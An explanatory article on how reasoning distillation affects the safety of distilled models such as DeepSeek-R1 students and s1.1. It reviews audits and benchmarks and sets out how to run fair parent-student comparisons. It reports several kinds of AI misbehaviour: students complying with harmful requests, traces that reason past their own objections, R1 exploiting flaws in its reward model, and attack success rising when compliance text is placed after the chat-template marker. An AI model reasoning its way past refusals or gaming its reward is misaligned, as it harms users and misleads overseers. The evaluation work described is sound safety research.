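# Distilled reasoning models compared with their parents: safety, robustness and privacy

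## How reasoning distillation works and which models it has produced

In reasoning distillation, one language model is trained on the written reasoning of another. The *teacher* model works through many problems and writes out its steps at length before each answer, producing a reasoning trace. Developers then train the *student*, usually a smaller model, on these traces until it writes in the same way.

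Developers create a student by further training an existing model on text from the teacher. The exact version they start from (a "checkpoint") is the student's *parent*. It provides the student's initial parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers set by earlier training.

The method became widely known in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, along with six much smaller students that anyone could download. DeepSeek promoted the students for their performance in mathematics and code. But chat models are also trained to behave in other ways, such as refusing to help with a crime, and the data used to distill these students contain little that would obviously maintain that behavior.

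### The R1 recipe

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the procedure. The team started with problems whose answers a machine can check and had the teacher write several responses to each. For mathematics, a program compared the final result with the known one, and for code it ran tests. Where simple rules were not enough, DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, judged the response against a reference answer. The team kept only the correct responses, then removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code, because people found them hard to read. About 600,000 examples remained.

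The team also added roughly 200,000 examples of other kinds, covering creative writing, factual questions, translation and questions about the model itself. Many came directly from the data DeepSeek had used to train V3. V3 wrote a chain of thought on request for some of the examples, but a simple "hello" got a reply with no reasoning. The students then trained on the whole collection two or three times.

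The exact total is 804,745 examples. The token shares below are calculated from DeepSeek's counts and average lengths. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Domain | Examples | Average tokens | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 49% | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 26% | 36% |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% | 1% |
| Logic puzzles | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% | 1% |
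| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 22% | 6% |

About 23% of the examples are outside mathematics, code and science, and nearly all of these are in the "general" row. The general examples are short, so they make up about 6% of the text.

None of the five categories is specific to safety, and the filters checked for correctness and readability, not harm. The general examples may well include some refusals, since they reuse material from V3, which refuses some harmful requests. DeepSeek does not report how many refusals they include.

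DeepSeek trained R1 in stages, and the checkpoint that generated the reasoning traces had been through only the first stage of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which dealt with reasoning. Training for harmlessness came in the second stage. The paper's section on distillation describes the data as "generated with DeepSeek-R1", which is slightly imprecise because most of the examples came from an unfinished R1 and V3 helped produce the rest. DeepSeek also trained R1 itself on these 800,000 examples and then put it through the harmlessness stage, but gave the students no further training.

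### The loss, and what it leaves out

The training is supervised fine-tuning, the plainest method there is. Write $x$ for a question, $y$ for the teacher's trace and answer together, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $\pi_\theta$ for the student with parameters $\theta$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make this quantity small:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta\left(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t}\right)$$

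$D$ is the collection of examples. At every position, the student assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the question and the teacher's text so far. The loss is higher when the student gives less probability to the token the teacher wrote. For example, a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, while 0.9 adds only 0.11. The formula sums over the teacher's tokens only, but developers may also include the question's tokens. Training on this loss requires only the teacher's text, so a team can distil from a model it reaches only through a paid interface, and the teacher and student can belong to different model families.

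This expression contains no reward term. The student never generates its own answers during training or gets a score for them, so it is not penalized for bad answers to questions outside $D$. The expression also contains no term for the parent, which only sets the initial value of $\theta$.

Reinforcement learning for language models usually includes a term that discourages the model from moving far from its parent. The objective that DeepSeek used for R1 subtracts a penalty, $\beta\, \mathbb{D}_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model. This penalty constrained R1 only loosely, because DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.001 and, in the first stage, replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. R1's students were trained without such a penalty, so how far they could move depended on the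 number and size of the updates. With batches of 64 examples, two or three passes over the training data come to roughly 25,000 to 38,000 updates. Learning rates started between 0.00002 for the largest student and 0.0001 for the smallest.

DeepSeek also released the students without any reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, although it expected reinforcement learning to improve them considerably. It wanted to show what distillation could do alone and left the further stage to other researchers. The students therefore had no later training step that might have restored refusal.

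### Why companies distil, and the students they have made

One reason to distil a reasoning model is to cut the cost of running it. Few organisations can run a model of 671 billion parameters, but students of 1.5 to 70 billion fit on far more modest hardware. At small sizes, distillation also works better than the main alternative, which is to train the small model directly with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek gave a 32-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. It reached 47.0% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. A student of the same size, trained on the 800,000 examples, reached 72.6%. Larger students can nearly match the R1 of January 2025. *DeepDistill* (2025) reports 79.2% for a 72-billion-parameter model after supervised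 fine-tuning alone, against 79.8% for R1.

The models below come up most often in tests of what distillation does to safety.

| Student | Parameters | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8 billion | 50.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% |
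| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70 billion | 70.0% |
| s1.1-32B | 32 billion | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 86.0% |

The first six models are the January 2025 set, and "Llama" is Meta's model family. The scores are only a rough guide because DeepSeek averaged 64 attempts per problem for its January students, whereas the s1.1 score comes from a single attempt.

s1.1 is the cheap one. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, wanted the simplest recipe that would produce a strong reasoning model. They gathered 59,029 questions, dropped the malformed ones and those that either of two existing Qwen models could already solve, and then picked 1,000 across 50 subject areas with a preference for long traces. Google's Gemini wrote the traces for the first version, s1. A week after releasing it, the team had R1 write new traces for the same 1,000 questions, and the result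 was s1.1, a clearly better model. By the team's own grading only 63% of the R1 traces end in a correct solution. They kept the wrong ones on purpose, since they were after the process of reasoning more than the answers.

Training the 32-billion-parameter s1 took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the cost at a few tens of dollars. The training consisted of 315 updates, roughly a hundredth as many as the R1 students received, with a peak learning rate of 0.00001. The same procedure produced s1.1, so if a behaviour disappears in that model, very little training was enough to remove it.

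s1.1 also gives the cleanest picture of what a developer gets for the money, because its exact parent has published scores. The parent, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, solved 26.7% of AIME 2024, or 8 problems of 30. The student solved 56.7%, or 17.

The last model in the table dates from May 2025, when DeepSeek updated R1. This release had a single student; the developer Simon Willison noted at the time that the January release had come in many more sizes. According to DeepSeek's model card, the company made the student by training Qwen3 8B Base on traces from the updated R1. Qwen3 8B Base is a *pretrained checkpoint*, meaning a model that has had no chat or safety training yet. Alibaba's own chat model from that checkpoint, Qwen3-8B, is the student's *instruct sibling*. The student scores 86.0% on AIME 2024 against the sibling's 76.0%, but 61.1% against 62.0% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level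 science questions. Part of the student's appeal was practical, since it runs on one graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory, according to *DeepSeek R1's update leads all open models*, a piece in the newsletter of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI.

### How a chat model learns to refuse

A pretrained checkpoint has learned to continue text, mostly from the web, and has no consistent tendency to refuse harmful requests. If someone asks it how to make a bomb, it produces a plausible continuation, which might be instructions, another question or a forum argument.

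Developers usually train that tendency into the model in two rounds. In the first, they fine-tune the model with the same loss as above, but on example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a polite refusal. The second round is reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a request, a separate *reward model* scores each one, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

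In R1's second stage, DeepSeek used a reward model trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe". It scored the whole response, including the reasoning trace, so that dangerous material in the reasoning would lower the score even if the answer was harmless. The questions for this reward-based training included 12,000 about harmlessness. DeepSeek used general instructions and preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training led R1 to exploit flaws in the reward model.

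Refusal acquired this way is probabilistic. It depends on the same parameters that the model uses to solve equations, so there is no separate set of safety parameters that a later developer could leave unchanged. Fine-tuning on mathematics adjusts these shared parameters to improve mathematical performance. If this also makes refusal less likely, a loss computed only on mathematics will not reflect it.

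Companies that host a model often add a filter outside it. DeepSeek's service, for example, checks each conversation against a list of keywords and sends suspicious ones to V3 for review. Someone who downloads a student model and runs it on their own machine doesn't get this protection.

### Attack success rate and over-refusal

Testers measure how well refusal works with two numbers. The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful or adversarial prompts that get an unsafe response, so lower is safer. Despite the name, the "attack" is often just a harmful request in plain words. *Over-refusal* is the refusal of harmless requests, reported as a share of the harmless prompts tested. Testers usually choose harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as "How to kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a computer program.

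Suppose a tester sends 200 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones to a parent and its student.

| | Unsafe answers to 200 harmful prompts | Attack success rate | Refusals of 100 harmless prompts | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 6 | 3% | 12 | 12% |
| Student | 130 | 65% | 2 | 2% |

This hypothetical student is more pleasant to use but much more dangerous. Neither the attack success rate nor the over-refusal rate is informative alone, because a model that refused every request would have a perfect attack success rate of 0% and an over-refusal rate of 100%.

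The attack success rate can depend heavily on the threshold for counting an answer as unsafe. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) used 313 harmful prompts from the StrongREJECT benchmark and had a language model rate each answer from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (extremely unsafe), with a threshold of 2. If five answers are rated 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5, the attack success rate is 60% when ratings of 2 and above count as unsafe, but 20% when only 4 and above count. Yong and Bach rated only the final answer, not the reasoning trace, so a model that worked out how to commit a crime in its trace but then declined to help would count as safe.

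By this measure, the baseline models had attack success rates below 5%. The corresponding reasoning models, including R1's students and s1.1, ranged from 60% to 95%, although nobody had trained them on anything harmful or tried to trick them. Distillation can't be the whole explanation, because some of the models in that range had learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. The baseline in such comparisons also isn't always the student's real parent, and a student trained from a pretrained checkpoint had no refusal training to lose. Still, such a large gap in something as basic as refusal raises doubt about whether students keep the other behaviours their parents learned in safety training, such as resisting manipulation, keeping personal data private and admitting that a question has no answer.

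## Choosing the baseline and setting up a fair comparison

A student model that complies with most harmful requests is unsafe regardless of what it is compared with. To show that distillation made it unsafe, testers need to run a second model on the same requests. What the result means depends on which of three candidates they choose as that second model.

| Baseline | What the comparison measures |
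|---|---|
| Parent | What training on the traces changed |
| Instruct sibling | What a user gives up by running the student instead of the ordinary chat model of the same size |
| Teacher | How far the student falls short of the model it imitates |

Only a comparison with the parent isolates the effect of distillation, because distillation is the only difference between the two models. The sibling is often a more useful baseline for someone choosing what to deploy, because they would never give customers a raw pretrained checkpoint.

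The teacher is the hardest baseline to interpret. R1 has almost ten times as many parameters as its largest student and over 400 times as many as its smallest, so size alone could explain a gap. The released R1 also went through harmlessness training after an earlier checkpoint had written most of the traces used to train the students. A student could therefore be less safe than R1 even if it copied its actual teacher perfectly. Testers should run the downloaded R1 rather than DeepSeek's own service, which adds filters. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the company rates the model as moderately safe without the filters, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and safer with them.

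### Where each student started

DeepSeek's model card for the January students lists the parent of each one. The table below adds the May 2025 student and s1.1-32B.

| Student | Parent | Had the parent been trained to refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | No |
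| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3 8B Base | No |
| s1.1-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Yes |

All the parents marked "No" are pretrained checkpoints. Alibaba had trained the two "Math" ones further on mathematics.

Distillation therefore removed safety training from only one DeepSeek student, the 70-billion-parameter Llama, whose parent is a finished chat model from Meta. DeepSeek turned the other parents into chat models without a dedicated safety stage. That doesn't make those students any safer, but it means their failures don't show how easily refusal training wears off. The s1.1 models are relevant to that question.

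DeepSeek may have added to the confusion by writing in the introduction to its paper that the students outperform "their original instruction-tuned counterparts", which sounds as if the students had started from chat models.

A pretrained parent is also hard to test. It may sometimes refuse, because web text contains chatbot answers. DeepSeek found many answers written by OpenAI's models in the web pages it used to pretrain V3. The parent may also ramble or respond to a harmful request with more questions, which a judge will probably mark as safe. A low attack success rate can therefore simply mean that the model doesn't hold a conversation.

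To isolate the effect of the reasoning traces, the tester can train a control model from the same parent, on the same questions and for the same number of updates, but with short ordinary answers instead of traces. Any difference between the control and the student then comes from the traces. Training such a control is affordable at the scale of s1.1.

### How published comparisons pair the models

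The broadest audit so far, *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), pairs each R1 student with the chat model of the same size and family. For example, it compares DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The paper calls this a matched baseline and labels the path between the two "Instruct → Distill", but DeepSeek did not build its students from the Instruct models. The comparison therefore measures three differences together: the student lacks Alibaba's chat and safety training, its parent had extra training in mathematics, and the student was then distilled. The pairing with Qwen2.5-Instruct is correct for the s1.1 models.

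Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tried harder to find the true parents. They tested five DeepSeek students and named the right parent for three of them, the 7B, 14B and 32B Qwen models. The parents they named for the other two don't match DeepSeek's model cards. They compared the May 2025 student with the finished chat model, Qwen3-8B, instead of the pretrained version it was built from. For the 70B Llama student, they used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct instead of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

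The Llama error matters because it affects the only DeepSeek student with a safety-trained parent. The faulty comparison also produced the paper's most striking result, a rise in the success rate of one type of attack from 7.9% for the supposed parent to 58.6% for the student. The difference between the two Meta chat releases probably doesn't account for a 51-point gap, but measuring how much it contributes would require running Llama 3.3.

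Where Li and colleagues did use the true pretrained parent as the baseline, the 32B student resisted that same type of attack better than its parent, and the 7B and 14B students showed little improvement. These results fit poorly with the paper's general finding that distillation systematically degrades safety, but they are roughly what one would expect if the parents weren't very safe to begin with.

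Yong and Bach name Qwen2.5-Instruct as the parent of their s1 models. For the students distilled from R1, they list only "Qwen" and "Llama-3.1", which could mean either pretrained checkpoints or chat models. The baselines' attack success rates are below 5%, which suggests chat models. In a footnote, they trace Nvidia's Nemotron reasoning model back through R1-Distill-Qwen to Qwen2.5-Instruct, whereas DeepSeek's model card points to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They also trained a Llama model on the s1 data and called it "Distilled-Llama-8B", which is very close to the name of DeepSeek's student. Recording the full name and version of each checkpoint would help anyone reusing such results avoid confusion.

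### The design of the Kini audit

Kini and colleagues tested 15 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on six kinds of behaviour.

| Dimension | Prompts | Conditions compared | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Harmful requests from the HADES collection | None | Attack success rate, and helpfulness on harmless requests |
| Toxicity | About 1,200 text openings that tend to draw offensive continuations | Instructions that are neutral, ask for offensive text or forbid it | Score from Perspective, an automatic toxicity rater |
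| Stereotyping | About 3,460 statements to agree or disagree with | Neutral instructions, or instructions to ignore policy, with or without a group to target | Share of responses that a judge model labels as stereotyped |
| Machine ethics | 1,000 short and 1,000 long moral scenarios | Neutral instructions or instructions to ignore morality; no worked examples or five | Correct verdicts and refusals |
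| Out-of-distribution robustness | News questions from 2023 and from August to December 2025 | Before or after the models' training data ends | Correct answers and refusals |
| Privacy | Prompts containing personal data about five people | No examples, three examples of disclosing data or three of refusing | Leaks and refusals |

They scored only the final answer, as a user would see it, and note that this misses unsafe material in the trace. They lacked the resources to test models of 70 billion parameters, which excluded the only DeepSeek student with a safety-trained parent. All their R1 comparisons are therefore between a student and a chat model it did not come from.

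Kini and colleagues sort the reasoning models into three groups according to how developers made them, but two of the groups, "SFT" (for supervised fine-tuning) and "Distill", both contain distilled reasoning models. The "SFT" group consists of s1.1 models, which learned from R1's traces, and the "Distill" group consists of R1 students. The two groups differ in the amount of data and in their parents, since the s1.1 models started from chat models and the R1 students in the audit did not. Comparing the two groups therefore can't show that distillation is less harmful than supervised fine-tuning.

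The third group, "GRPO", is named after the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek used for R1. Developers made its smallest member, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, by further training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with reinforcement learning, so the distilled model is the proper baseline for that extra step. The two models' toxicity scores are within one point of each other, so most of the change that the audit attributes to reinforcement learning was already present in the distilled model.

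Another problem with the group averages is that the baseline bar in the charts averages all five chat models, including those with no counterpart in the group beside it. On toxicity, scored from 0 to 100, the s1.1 models average 41.9 against this baseline of 17.7. The three chat models paired with s1.1 average 24.0, so using them as the baseline reduces the gap from 24 points to 18. The same correction reduces the gap for the R1 students from 2.6 points to 0.3. The per-model tables in the appendix are the better source.

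### Check that the student works

Before interpreting any change in safety, a tester should confirm that distillation improved the student as intended. Kini and colleagues report their 1.5B models' mathematics scores on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

| Model | MATH500 | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 49.8% | 70.7% | 6.7% |
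| s1.1-1.5B | 42.4% | 68.5% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 82.8% | 76.0% | 16.7% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 87.2% | 84.5% | 43.3% |

The smallest s1.1 model scores slightly below its baseline on all three tests. Its reasoning didn't improve, so any other changes in it were not a trade-off for better reasoning. The headline comparison obscures this by averaging the three reasoning models' MATH500 scores, which gives 70.8% against the baseline's 49.8%.

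A student can also fail to answer in the form a test requires, which can make it look cautious or ignorant. When Kini and colleagues asked s1.1-1.5B for a plain moral verdict, "wrong" or "not wrong", they recorded refusals on 100% of the short scenarios, but none when the prompt included five worked examples. The refusals were therefore probably format failures rather than objections to the questions. On the 2023 news questions, all three s1.1 models scored zero when the answer had to match exactly, yet 6% to 10% of their responses contained the right answer. Reading 50 responses by hand before trusting an automatic count will usually catch this problem.

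Reproducing a score published by the student's developer also helps, because a much lower result can reveal a wrong setting. But the benchmark has to be large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. Kini and colleagues measured 16.7% on AIME 2024 for the smallest R1 student, while DeepSeek reported 28.9%. With only 30 problems, that is 5 correct answers instead of the expected 8 or 9, and chance could easily produce that difference.

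### Settings that move the result

**Chat template.** Chat models learn from text in which special markers show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, and the chat template sets where these markers go. When Li and colleagues added text encouraging compliance just before the marker that opens the model's turn, attack success rose by 3 to 5 points on average. Similar text just after the marker raised it by 35 to 41 points. A tester who builds prompts by hand and misplaces a marker may therefore be measuring the effect of that mistake.

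For some models, the template also switches reasoning on or off. Qwen3 answers directly if the template inserts an empty reasoning trace. DeepSeek warns in its model card that R1 models sometimes skip the trace on their own, and recommends starting each response with the trace's opening marker. Testers should report how many responses contained a trace.

**Instructions and examples.** In its model card for the January models, DeepSeek advises against using a system prompt, the block of standing instructions placed before the user's message. The company also found that worked examples in the prompt consistently made R1 perform worse. The Kini audit uses system prompts throughout and worked examples in its privacy and ethics tests. This is legitimate because real users do both, but it may disadvantage R1's distilled models relative to ordinary chat models. Rerunning the tests with all instructions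 in the user's message and no examples would show how much this affects the results.

**Sampling.** A model picks each token partly at random, and the temperature setting controls how random the choice is. Yong and Bach, like Li and colleagues, used the developers' recommended settings. These reflect how people run the models, but the recommended temperature varies: Li and colleagues used 0.6 for one model and 1.1 for another. If the student and parent have different recommended temperatures, part of the gap between them may come from sampling. Also running both models at the same temperature would show whether it does. Several responses per prompt are better than one, because a model that refuses a harmful request nine times in ten is still unsafe if the user can regenerate the response.

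Yong and Bach limited reasoning traces to 500 tokens in their safety tests but allowed 8,000 when they measured mathematics and science. Most of the examples that R1's students learned from are far longer than 500 tokens, so the limit may cut off much of what a student would normally write. A longer trace might have led the model to comply, or to recognize the danger. Li and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens for the whole response. Whatever the limit, the tester needs a rule for responses that hit it before reaching an answer. Counting them as safe would raise a student's safety score simply because it writes long responses.

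**Judge and threshold.** Yong and Bach used GPT-5 as the judge and counted an answer as unsafe if it scored at least 2 out of 5, which is a low threshold. A score of 2 requires only one non-trivial detail about how to carry out the request, or some vague guidance, while a 3 requires an accurate outline. In a set of cases where s1.1-7B had reasoned its way past its own objections, about 90% of the answers scored 3. Raising the threshold to 3 would have changed little for these answers, but at 4 most of them would have counted as safe.

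The judge is also instructed to ignore the model's willingness and rate only the content. A student that agrees and then writes nonsense gets a 1, the same as a refusal. This makes a weak model look safer than an equally willing but competent one, which is another reason to check capability first. Li and colleagues used a different kind of judge, Qwen3Guard, which Alibaba built to classify content as safe or unsafe. Attack success rates from the two judges are not interchangeable.

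### Scoring the answer, the trace or both

Li and colleagues count a response as unsafe if either its reasoning trace or its answer is unsafe. For four models that can reason or answer directly, they also report results for the trace and the answer separately. The figures come from SorryBench, a set of 9,236 unsafe prompts, many of them disguised with jailbreak techniques.

| Model | Unsafe trace | Unsafe answer | Either | Unsafe answer, reasoning off |
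|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 9.5% | 11.5% | 15.6% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.8% | 13.3% | 21.9% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 9.9% | 9.3% | 15.4% | 6.5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.6% | 9.1% | 12.3% | 14.9% |

Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning raises Qwen3-32B's attack success rate by a factor of 3.1, from 7.0% to 21.9%. But the higher figure counts a response as a failure if either the reasoning trace or the answer is unsafe, while a direct response has only an answer to judge. When only answers are compared, the rate rises from 7.0% to 13.3%, which is less than double. Only the trace was unsafe in about 9% of cases, and only the answer in about 5%.

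The same asymmetry arises whenever a student writes traces and its parent doesn't. A fair headline figure covers answers alone. Traces should be reported separately beside it, because anyone who downloads the model can read them, and a working recipe does as much harm in a trace as in an answer.

Each row describes a single set of parameters, so training can't explain the differences between the last column and the others. If a student reasons and its parent answers directly, part of the gap between them may therefore come from the reasoning itself rather than from anything the student forgot. Running the student with an empty reasoning trace helps separate these two effects.

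Traces are also harder to judge. Li and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard sometimes flags a trace just for discussing a harmful request that the model then refuses. For one such refusal by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, repeated runs of the judge returned "safe" about 80% of the time, "controversial" 10% and "unsafe" 10%. So they ran the judge nine times on each response and took the majority verdict. If the runs are independent, this reduces a 10% chance of a wrong "unsafe" to below 0.1%. Voting doesn't correct cases the judge gets wrong most of the time. To catch those, someone has to hand-label a sample of responses from both models, since a judge that flags traces too readily will also flag the student too readily.

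### Comparing the models prompt by prompt

Suppose a tester has chosen the right parent, fixed the settings and run both models on 313 harmful prompts. These counts are invented:

| | Parent's answer unsafe | Parent's answer safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Student's answer unsafe** | 10 | 190 |
| **Student's answer safe** | 5 | 108 |

The student's attack success rate is 63.9% (200 of 313), compared with 4.8% (15 of 313) for the parent, a difference of 59.1 percentage points.

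A different set of 313 prompts would have given a slightly different result, and a 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. Both models answered the same prompts, so the calculation should use the pairs. Let $b$ be the number of prompts on which only the student was unsafe, $c$ the number on which only the parent was, and $n$ the total. The difference $d$ and its standard error are

$$d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

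With $b = 190$, $c = 5$ and $n = 313$, the standard error is 2.96 points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference, from 53.3 to 64.9 points.

In this example, pairing makes almost no difference. Treating the models as if they had answered separate sets of prompts also gives 53.3 to 64.9, because the parent failed so rarely that few prompts made both models fail. Pairing matters when both models fail on many of the same prompts, as they might under a strong jailbreak. In another invented case, both models respond unsafely to 100 prompts, only the student to another 30, and only the parent to another 10. The student's unsafe rate is 41.5% and the parent's is 35.1%, a difference of 6.4 points.

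| Method | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|
| Paired | 2.5 to 10.3 points |
| Unpaired | −1.2 to 14.0 points |

The paired interval excludes zero, but the unpaired one includes it, so a tester who used the unpaired interval would report no clear change. Some prompts are harder for both models to resist, and pairing removes this shared variation from the comparison. To get an equally narrow interval from separate sets of prompts, the tester would need nearly four times as many prompts for each model.

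The paired interval takes no extra computation, only a record of each model's result on each prompt. Published papers often give just the two overall rates, which aren't enough to reconstruct the interval. The record also shows on which prompts the two models' results differ. In the first example, the student's responses to the five prompts on which only the parent was unsafe are worth reading, because the student may have refused or may just have failed to produce anything usable.

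If the tester collects several responses per prompt, the unit of analysis is still the prompt, so five responses to each of 313 prompts do not give 1,565 independent observations. The tester should calculate each model's share of unsafe responses on each prompt, then analyse the 313 differences between those shares. When $b + c$ is small, say below 25, the formula above becomes unreliable, and testers usually replace it with an exact version of McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts where the models disagree. An audit with dozens of comparisons, like that of Kini and colleagues, also needs to account for the number of comparisons, since about one in twenty 95% intervals will exclude zero even where nothing has changed.

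## Testing refusal, toxicity and bias

The simplest safety test gives the model harmful requests in plain words, with nothing added to get around its training. A model that fails is unsafe for ordinary use, because getting a harmful answer from it takes no skill.

### The R1 student with a safety-trained parent

In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran this test on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and its true parent, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Their largest prompt set, AirBench, has 5,694 requests covering 314 kinds of risk that its developers took from government regulations and company policies.

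Three smaller sets come from CyberSecEval, a suite of cybersecurity tests. The MITRE set has 377 requests for help with cyberattacks, one for each technique in a catalogue of attackers' methods. The code-interpreter set has 500 requests to write or run malicious code. The spear-phishing set has 200 conversations in which the model is instructed to trick a second model, playing the victim, into revealing sensitive information or running malware.

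GPT-4o judged the responses. A response counted as safe only if it contained nothing that would help with the request, and a phishing conversation only if the model never attempted the attack.

| Test | Parent safe | Student safe | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AirBench | 52.9% | 46.0% | −6.9 (−8.7 to −5.1) |
| MITRE | 27.1% | 22.3% | −4.8 (−10.9 to 1.3) |
| Code interpreter | 70.4% | 43.2% | −27.2 (−33.1 to −21.3) |
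| Spear phishing | 4.0% | 0.0% | −4.0 |

Zhou and colleagues published only overall rates, so these intervals are unpaired. As it stands, the MITRE difference could be chance.

The phishing difference is small but harder to attribute to chance. The student attacked in all 200 conversations and the parent in 192, so only the student attacked in the 8 where they differed. A split of 8 to 0 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

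The parent also did badly. It helped with nearly three quarters of the MITRE requests and attacked in 96% of the phishing conversations, so there was little refusal for distillation to remove. Other reasoning models can score higher, as OpenAI's o3-mini was safe on 80.9% of the MITRE requests and in 95.0% of the phishing conversations.

The AirBench average also masks both losses and gains in safety. The student was more than 20 points less safe than its parent in categories such as "security risks" and "operational misuses", but 11 points safer on hate and toxicity.

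### Students that lost far more

In *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025) gave StrongREJECT prompts to the same 70B student and to three students that other teams had distilled from Qwen chat models: s1.1-32B and two OpenThinker models. They used GPT-4o to count the refusals, then repeated the test with an empty reasoning trace.

| Student | Parent refused | Student refused | Student refused, empty trace |
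|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 95.2% | 37.3% | 79.8% |
| OpenThinker-32B | 95.0% | 46.0% | 88.5% |
| s1.1-32B | 95.0% | 49.4% | 64.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 95.6% | 89.2% | 99.2% |

All four parents are finished chat models, so the first two columns show a real loss of refusal. The last column helps show how much of that loss depends on writing a trace. OpenThinker-32B regains most of its refusals when it answers directly, so training had left its tendency to refuse largely intact. s1.1-32B regains only a third of what it lost, and its refusal rate is 30 points below its parent's even when neither model reasons.

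Running a student with an empty reasoning trace is useful as a diagnostic but is a poor fix, because it weakens the model's general performance. The 70B student's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 71.6% to 41.2%.

Yong and Bach found the largest gap in attack success, with rates below 5% for the baselines and between 60% and 95% for the reasoning models. Their threshold for an unsafe answer is lenient, but the baselines almost never crossed it.

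A stricter threshold would narrow the gap but not close it. s1.1-7B gave unsafe answers to 80.2% of the prompts. Across the models, between 20% and 60% of unsafe answers followed a trace that contained objections and then arguments for dismissing them. Of the s1.1-7B answers of this kind that Yong and Bach examined, about 90% scored 3. Even if such answers made up only 20% of s1.1-7B's unsafe answers and all the others scored 2, about 14% of its answers would still be unsafe at a threshold of 3.

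The audit by Kini and colleagues also found that R1's smaller students respond less safely than chat models. On harmful requests from the HADES collection, about 20% of the students' responses were safe, compared with about 80% of the chat models'. These chat models are the students' siblings, not their parents, so the gap can't be attributed to distillation alone.

### Milder results in Chinese

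A team at the telecoms company China Unicom tested all six January students in Chinese (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*). The team used multiple-choice questions to test whether a model could identify risky content, and open questions to test whether it would refuse a risky request and whether its response was harmful.

On average, accuracy at identifying risk fell from 76.17% to 74.00%. The refusal rate changed little, from 60.7% to 59.4%, and harmful responses fell from 5.58% to 3.13%.

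| Student | Risk identified: baseline → student | Harmful responses: baseline → student |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 51.5% → 54.4% | 15.8% → 7.1% |
| Qwen-7B | 70.0% → 66.5% | 7.1% → 3.0% |
| Llama-8B | 69.2% → 76.5% | 3.7% → 3.0% |
| Qwen-14B | 91.6% → 81.9% | 0.0% → 1.3% |
| Qwen-32B | 87.7% → 82.1% | 0.0% → 0.9% |
| Llama-70B | 87.4% → 82.6% | 6.9% → 3.5% |

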